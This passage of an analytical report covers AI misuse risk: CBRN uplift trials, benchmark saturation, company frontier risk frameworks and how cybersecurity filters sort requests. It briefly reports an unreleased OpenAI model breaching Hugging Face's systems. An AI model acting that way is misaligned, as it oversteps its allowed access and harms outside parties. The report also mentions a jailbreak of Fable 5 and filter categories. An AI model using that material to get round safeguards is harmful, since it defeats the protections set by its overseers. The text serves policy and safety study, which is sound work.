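Anthropic's trials were small and covered only biology. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights reported a much larger trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a language model from the start. Others first used a search engine, and about half of them returned on another day to improve their plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

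The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content moderation, and the model no longer met the threshold in a repeat test.

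Gupta and colleagues also set a danger line for the quality of the model's teaching. The model would cross it if experts rated at least 10% of the sampled work as expert-level. It did so in all four fields, with 19% in biology and 69% in chemistry, yet neither biology nor chemistry showed material uplift. The researchers checked this line only for people who had the model, so crossing it shows that the model can teach well but doesn't show that its users planned better than people with a search engine.

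Their standard for material uplift is demanding and includes a statistical correction to prevent false alarms when researchers compare many scores at once. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the correction can also hide real risks, and recommend reporting results with and without it. A company deciding whether to release a model should probably worry more about missing a danger than about a false alarm. If so, the null results for chemistry and biology are less reassuring than they look.

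A trial can also use another model as the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who had Beam, a model then awaiting release, with novices who had Kimi K3. This is closer to the choice an attacker faces in late 2026 than a comparison with the internet alone, but it measures only what Beam adds to Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and the developer concluded that neither model materially helped novices. The sample was small and included a large outlier, so that conclusion is uncertain. An outlier in this kind of trial is worth examining, because one unusually successful novice may matter more than the average.

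### From the screen to the laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 appear to contradict each other. In one, novices with AI models did far better than novices without them. In the other, the models made no significant difference to how many people finished the work. Both studies used the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the model generation can't explain the different results.

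The large effect comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, some of which were questions and others of which required programming. Access to language models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. Their accuracy was about 3.5 times as high. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though this may overstate the novices' relative ability, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

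The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one long virology task, novices with models scored slightly worse than those without, 53% against 58%. Everyone had received the published paper containing the key method, which left much less for a model to add. Missing instructions and some refusals also affected that task, but the better baseline the paper gave everyone is a plausible reason the uplift disappeared.

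The null result comes from a trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks. They assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The central tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones.

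Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% without, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance. Those with models also finished about six days sooner on average. Across four tasks, the group with models had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A combined analysis of the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74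 to 2.62. A fivefold uplift is therefore very unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a doubling.

The participants' experience explains much of the gap between the two studies. Models gave usable steps for growing cells, but often got the DNA sequences and materials wrong in the assembly task, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People learn what healthy cells look like, or how to keep a dish sterile, more easily by watching someone than by reading a description. In a task done on a computer, the answer is the finished product, so a good answer leads directly to a better score.

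Even the laboratory trial left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. On the other hand, the models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

### Speeding up experts

Experts are harder to study than novices. Many can already complete the task, so their success rate has little room to rise. They are expensive to recruit, and their skills vary so much that small groups of them are hard to compare. Their projects can also last for months, and an expert who has completed one can't repeat it with a model as if for the first time.

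The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI is more likely to give experts in the relevant field speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than entirely new abilities. A trial that counts only successes would record little or none of these gains.

Anthropic tried to estimate how much time AI saved in a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Expert graders thought the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, this implies the teams worked 20 to 48 times faster.

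No team did the work without the model, so the speed-up is based on the graders' guesses, and people are often bad at guessing how long a project will take. The speed-up also covers only the planning. If the plan then needed a year of greenhouse work, cutting the planning from 73 days to two would shorten the whole project by about a sixth.

The exercise also tested whether a model could replace specialist knowledge. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included a specialist in plant disease. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the teams with specialists did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Both results suggest that the model closes much of the gap between generalists and specialists, but there were too few teams for their ranking to mean much.

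### When a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to write working exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245, so the next model can improve by at most five.

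Saturation matters most for tests that companies use to rule out danger. If a model fails an easy test of a necessary skill, it probably can't do harder work that depends on that skill. Once a model passes, the test can no longer rule out danger, but passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it left out the chemical and biological evaluations that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated.

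A company can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. Anthropic retired CyberGym, which tested whether models could reproduce known flaws, and now reports results on ExploitGym, which tests whether they can turn such flaws into working exploits. Harder tests are more difficult to mark, especially in biology. Anthropic plans to drop one test of DNA design because the automatic marking can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a working virus. Checking every design in a laboratory would be slow and, for a dangerous virus, unacceptable.

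Trials with people have no such ceiling yet, but they can take months, and a company may release several models in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting the uplift of each new model from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift was worryingly high. The method needs benchmarks on which scores can still rise. If two models both score 100%, it predicts the same uplift for both, even if one of them is far more useful to an attacker.

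## How company risk frameworks treat uplift and acceleration

Trials and benchmarks can estimate how much a model helps someone do harm, but people must decide how much help is too much. The largest AI companies record that decision in published policies called frontier risk frameworks. Each framework centers on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

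Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April 17. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. The oldest of the four is version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, which OpenAI has promised to revise.

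OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the highest level, but it seems not to have done so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, promises a revision that combines safeguards for training and for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes to Astra's hacking ability and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI rated Astra Critical two weeks later, and no new version of the framework appears to have come out by early December.

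Under version 2, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The restrictions OpenAI described in August were narrower. It had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and other work on Astra could continue once that work met new rules on isolation and monitoring. Version 2 doesn't define the Critical standard, so OpenAI decides for itself whether such rules are enough.

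### What the thresholds count

The table sorts the thresholds by the kind of help they count. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| What counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to novices | People with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | Novices create known biological or chemical threats | Groups with low to medium resources cause more severe CBRN harm | Small groups with low or moderate skill complete complex chemical or biological work |
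| Help to experts, or their replacement | A model stands in for world-leading weapons specialists | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat | No separate threshold | Skilled groups produce high-impact agents, known or new |
| Removal of bottlenecks | No separate threshold | A model removes what limits the scale of hacking | Implied by "uplift" in hacking | Part of the tests for hacking and scams |
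| Full automation | A model replaces all of the company's AI researchers | A model makes a biological threat, attacks hardened systems or does AI research without people | A model replaces any of the company's AI research teams | A model finds and exploits serious software flaws |
| Acceleration | AI progress doubles in speed | AI progress becomes five times as fast | AI progress speeds up substantially | Attacks, scams and new biological agents take much less time or money |

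Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and deploy them. The threshold covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

OpenAI's High threshold in biology is similar. A model reaches it by giving novices, meaning anyone with basic relevant training, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI counts only creating the threat, while Anthropic's wording also includes deploying it. A model that gave good laboratory advice but was useless for any later step could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold first.

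Google sorts attackers by their resources instead of their skill. A model reaches its threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Like the formula for gain, this threshold uses expected harm. In April, Google added a lower level for help that could lead to significant but not severe harm, where it applies proportionately lighter measures.

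Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that help experts, which it revised in May 2026. The threshold concerns a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and several people with recent doctorates from top universities. The team wants to develop a new chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team can manage without that specialist with the model's help.

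The frameworks differ most on hacking. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model equipped with tools reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. A model reaches Google's threshold if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.

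Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for hacking, so Anthropic has not stated in this policy how good at hacking a model must be before particular safeguards become necessary. Fable 5 still launched with filters for hacking, which shows that a company may add safeguards even without a threshold.

### Where acceleration is an explicit test

Meta's threat scenarios cover models that make attacks faster or cheaper, including for people who could already carry them out. A hacking scenario counts if a model helps attackers compromise a typically defended system "for significantly less cost and/or time" than they could without frontier AI. The same test applies to large-scale scams, and to finding and exploiting flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. In biology, Meta includes a model that lets a group with extensive resources "meaningfully accelerate the development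 of a novel biological agent".

The tests that Meta describes for hacking are less direct. The company begins with simple challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is moderate or lower. This is a sensitive screen. If $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

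$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which reaches 75% when $p$ is only about 13%. A model that passes counts provisionally as high risk until Meta has tried it on realistic networks and real software. But the examples of success at that stage are breaking in without setting off an alarm, or producing a working exploit. They show what the model can do alone, and leave open how much time or money it would save a human attacker.

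Other companies' frameworks mostly leave acceleration in misuse implicit. Google's thresholds count added harm, and an attacker who works faster causes more harm in a year. But its CBRN threshold covers only groups with low to medium resources, so it would exclude a state weapons laboratory that doubled its speed. OpenAI will track a field only if the harm is not already possible at that scale, for that cost or by that kind of attacker. Scale and cost therefore help determine which fields get a threshold, but neither of OpenAI's biology thresholds mentions them.

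OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written to meet legal requirements, puts a model that gives experts minor uplift in the lowest of three CBRN tiers. The middle tier concerns novices making known threats, and the top tier includes experts making new ones. A model that let an expert make a known pathogen in a tenth of the usual time does not clearly fit any of these tiers. Such a model would probably also help novices enough to reach the middle tier, but a specialised tool that only experts could operate might not.

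Anthropic comes closest to a general test of acceleration. It is concerned about AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large and excellent research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, and it names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now it tests for this only in AI research because, it says, current models are probably strongest there, progress is easier to assess, and faster AI research could soon lead to the other dangers. A model that halved the time needed to design a missile would fit the general description, but that alone would not trigger the test Anthropic applies.

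### What a doubled rate of progress means

A model meets the test for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. An actual or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress also meets the test if automation is plausibly a major reason for it.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with "effective scale-up", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in the algorithms that use it. In its example, computing power triples in a normal year and the algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one:

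$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

Gains of 9-fold a year compound, so two normal years of progress amount to an 81-fold scale-up. An 18-fold scale-up is worth only about 1.3 normal years, since $\ln 18 / \ln 9 \approx 1.3$.

Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. Suppose AI tools double the rate at which algorithms improve, so that efficiency rises ninefold in a year instead of threefold, while computing power still only triples. The combined scale-up is then 3 × 9 = 27, which equals one and a half normal years of progress. To reach 81, or two normal years, while computing power still only triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three times their usual rate of progress.

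The doubling must hold relative to both the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to lead to still faster progress.

In July, Anthropic decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress declined enough that the overall pace stayed the same.

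This differs from uplift, which would count the model's help. Anthropic's choice makes sense for a threshold meant to address AI progress that feeds on itself, but it would be a poor test for weapons development. A weapons team that finishes in half the time because of a model is more dangerous, whether or not the field as a whole has sped up.

OpenAI sets a much higher bar for its Critical level. One way to reach it is to complete a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. If a normal year brings a ninefold scale-up, a year at five times the pace would bring $9^5$, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI's High level comes much earlier, when a model has the same effect, compared with 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This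 level measures productivity, so OpenAI could reach it before overall progress has sped up much.

Google's acceleration threshold, which uses no number, is met when models have already sped up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A separate automation threshold is met when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends stronger protection against theft for models at the automation level, because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build much more powerful ones.

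### How many novices, and how much automation

OpenAI's biology threshold does not specify how many novices a model must help. Suppose that 1,000 people with basic training try to make a known pathogen, and one would succeed with the tools of 2021. If a model raises that number to three, it has tripled the danger, though almost everyone still fails. If it raises the number to 300, it has clearly passed the threshold. The word "enables" in the threshold could cover either case, and even the smaller increase matters for a pathogen that might start an epidemic.

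The omission makes evidence hard to apply. In Active Site's laboratory trial, about 5% of novices with models finished all three central tasks, roughly the same share as novices without them. If the figures had been 10% with models and 5% without, people could reasonably have disagreed about whether the models had reached High. Amazon's researchers avoided some of this difficulty by choosing a minimum improvement before their trial began, but that minimum applied to the quality of plans, not the number of people who succeeded.

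For its automated tests, OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, then weighs the results alongside expert opinion and other evidence. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This makes the lack of an agreed figure less important, as long as OpenAI remains cautious. But if OpenAI rated a model below High and an outside expert disagreed, they would have no such figure to settle the disagreement.

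Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has the same gap. Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast for a company to specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model is dangerous, so it asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe. It concedes that this flexibility means developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties would ideally judge the arguments.

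The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a different complaint, that OpenAI's High threshold for hacking requires "automating", when AI might give human hackers a massive boost well before it automates their work.

Suppose an attack takes a gang 100 hours of work and a model takes over 90 of them. A person must still approve each target and handle whatever goes wrong, so the attack is not fully automated, but the gang can now carry out up to ten times as many attacks. Going from 90% automation to 100% might matter even more, since the gang would no longer need anyone's time, but partial automation could already greatly increase the number of victims.

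OpenAI's threshold is that a model removes bottlenecks, "including by" automating certain kinds of work, so automation could be an example rather than a requirement. If skilled labour is the bottleneck, a model that does 90% of that labour has arguably removed the bottleneck. However, both examples in the text involve automation, and the corresponding tier in OpenAI's newer framework repeats them. That framework puts material help with active attacks in the lowest tier if the methods are already known.

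On balance, the autumn attacks fit the middle tier better than the lowest. The criminals used known weaknesses, which suggests the lowest tier, but they also worked much faster and on more targets. OpenAI gives the ability to "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks" as an example for the middle tier. The attackers used older models with borrowed software, so a company that tested such a model without that software could easily have rated it too low. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing with the best supporting software available, and it treats the result as a lower bound on what users may achieve.

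OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High rating as a precaution, without waiting for proof of automation, so the criticism is stronger against the framework's text than against what OpenAI has done so far. The same commentary argues that misuse in biology and hacking is relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own computers, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light first and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is more reassuring for hacking than for biology, where the first successful attack could be the large one. It doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, because the company can't withdraw them.

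### Comparison with rivals

Most of these thresholds have a fixed baseline. OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Meta's for hacking scenarios is a world without frontier AI. A rival's release therefore can't move a model back below these thresholds, even though the release raises the real baseline and shrinks the model's unsafe request space.

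A company next decides what safeguards a dangerous model needs. At this step, Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to increase the risk materially if another company's model has reached the same capability level with weaker safeguards. Google lists this comparison among its considerations for misuse, but not for models that speed up AI research.

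OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

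Comparisons like these rest on marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what other models already pose. Anthropic reasoned this way about Fable 5's filters, since refusing help that attackers can get elsewhere prevents little harm. In its policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that approach in the version 3 rewrite of February 2026.

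The objection is that a baseline that includes other companies' models rises with every release. Suppose burglars in a city steal €100,000 a year from safes, and each new model is allowed to add at most €5,000 to that, compared with the models already available. If five companies release better models one after another and each adds €4,000, every release is within the limit, but the yearly total rises by €20,000.

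| Release | Added to the latest baseline | Added to the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Second | €4,000 | €8,000 |
| Third | €4,000 | €12,000 |
| Fourth | €4,000 | €16,000 |
| Fifth | €4,000 | €20,000 |

Every company has kept to the limit, yet thefts have risen by a fifth. If the increase were measured from the original baseline, only the first release would have been acceptable. A company can lower the baseline again by withdrawing a model from its own service, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

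A fixed baseline can instead overstate the effect of a single release. If a sixth company then released a copy of the fifth model, a comparison with the original baseline would attribute €20,000 of thefts to that release, although blocking it might prevent none. A sensible policy needs a fixed baseline to measure how dangerous the situation has become and a current one to measure how much a single company can do about it.

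How much risk OpenAI would add by weakening its safeguards depends on how easily attackers can switch models. Suppose a rival blocks 20% of harmful requests and OpenAI blocks 80%. If OpenAI cut its figure to 30%, it would still be more protective than the rival. The cut would change little if every attacker already used the rival's model. But it would immediately help attackers who don't know about the rival, can't get an account there, or find its model worse at their task. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out the cut in that case. The condition is less effective against several small cuts, none of which looks meaningful alone.

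Anthropic tries to limit the problem by making it harder to use the argument without disclosing it. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk from all developers' models. If it considers the risk across the industry high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of the justification, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

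But Anthropic has also promised to delay in two situations. If it builds a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards, and delay until it can. These promises don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

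Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, mainly to predict its abilities and risks. Its basic rule for release, which makes no allowance for careless rivals, is that a high-risk model needs safeguards that reduce its risk to a moderate level.

### What the companies leave to ordinary policy

These frameworks cover only the gravest harms. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Fraud rarely comes near that scale. A scam that took $2,000 from each victim would need 100 million victims to reach $200 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore handle fraud through their usage policies and by monitoring for misuse. Meta is the exception and lists large-scale scams as a possible catastrophe in the cybersecurity section of its framework. It describes AI that finds victims,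 builds trust with them over long conversations and moves the money, all with little human effort.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. Under the first version, a model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI now says that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It relies instead on rules against political manipulation and on investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that needing help from society doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking the risk itself. He also had OpenAI's o3 model assess the company's argument, and o3 recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research.

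Google kept a manipulation threshold, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Most propaganda and deceptive advertising would fall short of this, so ordinary policy would still cover them at Google too.

OpenAI leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons for different reasons. It lists them only as a subject for research, although their potential harm is clearly large enough to include them. It says that the necessary expertise is classified and fissile material is very hard to obtain, so it cannot fully study the risk by itself. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons.

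### Legal duties

Companies wrote the first of these frameworks voluntarily, but some must now publish one by law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to maintain a safety and security framework. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act.

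OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. The document serves as the company's framework under the Californian act and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code. It covers models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on how much computing power went into training them.

The legal version covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The $200 billion scam is far above that figure. A scam that took $2,000 from each of 500,000 victims would just reach it, if a court accepted that the separate thefts were one incident.

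It also includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its framework a year earlier. The practical effect is limited so far. OpenAI has set no capability tiers for manipulation and argues that monitoring after release is better than testing beforehand. The upper two tiers for hacking and biology closely follow OpenAI's existing High and Critical thresholds. The law has made OpenAI consider more kinds of harm, but OpenAI still decides how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

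Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps its legal commitments in separate documents. In the policy, it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as California defines it. Anthropic can change the policy with its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

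## How the line between allowed and blocked requests is drawn

Crossing a capability threshold commits a company to safeguards but doesn't determine which requests to block. A filter can't compare a message about a mail server with a phrase like "additional expected harm at severe scale", so people first have to turn the concern behind the threshold into rules about particular tasks.

### From a worry to a rule

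Drawing the line starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and the steps they would have to take. For example, a gang that wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom has to get into the network, spread from one machine to the next, avoid the antivirus software and scramble the files. Someone might ask an AI model for help with any of these steps, so the threat model yields a list of harmful tasks.

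The list alone is too blunt, because the hospital's security staff do some of the same things when they test their defences. The company therefore sorts the tasks into categories by how it wants to treat them. It also needs borderline examples, since two people can read the same category differently. A backup program and ransomware may both encrypt every file on a disk, so the rules have to specify when a request to debug such a program is acceptable. Exceptions allow harmless requests that the wording of the rules would otherwise block, such as a student's question about a famous attack.

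Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised its biology filter for Fable 5. Anthropic rewrote the filter's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and spelled out harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then retrained the filter on examples based on the new rules and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research. Rewriting the rules alone took several weeks, so a filter of this kind can lag well behind a change in what models can do.

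### Four categories for cybersecurity

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the categories its cybersecurity filters use. The company sorts tasks mainly by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Two examples | Reason | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water plant through its computers | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block |
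| High-risk dual use | Writing an exploit; breaking into a network to test its defences | Professionals do this every day, but it imitates a real attack | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach; testing the encryption that protects web traffic | Defenders use it more than attackers | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
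| Benign | Installing security updates; taking malware apart to see how it works | Defenders gain, with little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

Comparing how much attackers and defenders benefit explains the ban on ransomware better than it explains some other bans. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software and copying data out of a network. It prohibits both anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks, so the amount of harm matters as well as who benefits.

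A simple inequality combines the two. Suppose a share $q$ of the people who send a particular request are attackers. Answering adds harm $h$ for each attacker and value $v$ for everyone else, measured in the same units. Blocking the request is better on balance if

$$q\,h > (1-q)\,v$$

If one sender in 50 is an attacker, blocking a request is justified only when the harm from each attacker ($h$) is more than 49 times the value to each legitimate user ($v$). Requests for ransomware meet this condition because $v$ is close to zero, and requests for help sabotaging a water plant meet it because $h$ is enormous. For a test break-in, both $h$ and $v$ are large, so the decision depends on the share of senders who are attackers ($q$). Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and the request itself seldom proves either.

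Prohibited and benign tasks can involve the same material. For example, debugging malware and tampering with a computer's logs are prohibited, but taking malware apart to understand it and analysing logs are benign. A filter that checked only for words such as "malware" would get half of these wrong, so the filter has to identify what the user wants done.

The filters also leave gaps between the areas they cover. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters cover deceptive emails that deliver malware, but not those that only ask for a bank transfer, which count as fraud. Game cheating and automated ticket buying also fall outside these filters. Separate filters block some of these excluded activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. An email that sends its victim to a fake login page is harder to classify, because stealing passwords is high-risk dual use but scams without malware are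 usually out of scope.

### Flaws that other models cannot find

Anthropic's July rules placed work on software flaws in different risk categories. Fixing simple or already known flaws counted as benign, and Fable 5 could help with it. Finding a flaw that other models or tools could already find was low-risk. Finding one that "other widely available models" could not easily find was high-risk, and Anthropic aimed to block it.

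Let $F$ be the set of flaws that Fable 5 can find, and $O$ the set that at least one other widely available model can find. The rule blocks

$$B = F \setminus O$$

which is everything in $F$ that is not in $O$. Suppose Fable 5 can find 100 flaws in a mail program and other models can find 60 of them. The rule blocks the other 40. If a rival then releases a model that finds 25 of those 40, the rule should block only 15, although Fable 5 and the wording of the rule are unchanged. If Anthropic next improves Fable 5 so that it finds 30 flaws beyond any other model's reach, the number rises to 45. The boundary moves whenever any company releases a good enough model, and could move back if a company withdrew one.

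Anthropic's own releases also count as widely available models. Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, let every user search source code for flaws, according to Anthropic. From that day, a widely available model could find any flaw in source code that Opus 5 could, so the rule for Fable 5 should have loosened even if no competitor had released anything.

The rule is also hard to apply to a single request. A security check of some code might find a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a handful of experts would notice, and usually neither the user nor the filter can predict which. To follow the rule exactly, Anthropic would have to let Fable 5 search the code, run the other models on it, and withhold any flaws they missed. Even that would not be conclusive, because a model that misses a flaw once may find it on the tenth attempt.

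Anthropic also describes its target as very complex flaws that usually only top security experts can identify. This standard is easier to judge, but it is different because people will still need expert skill to find these flaws after ordinary models have learned to find them.

The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported in June shows how far practice can depart from the relative rule. Anthropic investigated and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Finding those flaws was acceptable under the relative rule, but Fable 5's filters were meant to block it because it fell within the safety margin. Anthropic responded to the report by tightening the block. Government pressure probably made a looser line difficult to defend that month.

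By September, Anthropic had drawn the line differently. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new model could search for vulnerabilities but would still redirect requests to write exploits, test a network by breaking in, or scan compiled programs. Programmers write source code, which is compiled into the program that a computer runs. Anthropic blocks searches of compiled programs because attackers use such searches more often. This makes sense because a company usually has the source code of its own software, while an outsider may have only the compiled program. But a hospital that wants to check software it has bought may also have only the compiled program.

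Anthropic justified the change by the work's value to defenders and did not claim that other models had caught up. The new rule is much easier to apply, because a filter can check whether a file is source code, and the answer doesn't change when a rival releases a new model. But the rule no longer tracks uplift. If Fable 5.1 can find a flaw that no other model can, anyone with the source code can now ask it to, including attackers if the software is open source. Attackers would still need to get the exploit elsewhere.

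Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity filters in its coding tool intervene about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's earlier filters did. Some of that drop comes from Anthropic now allowing a search it used to block on purpose, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the filters have become at applying any one rule. The same rule can also be applied more strictly to some models than others. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

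### Why biology is harder

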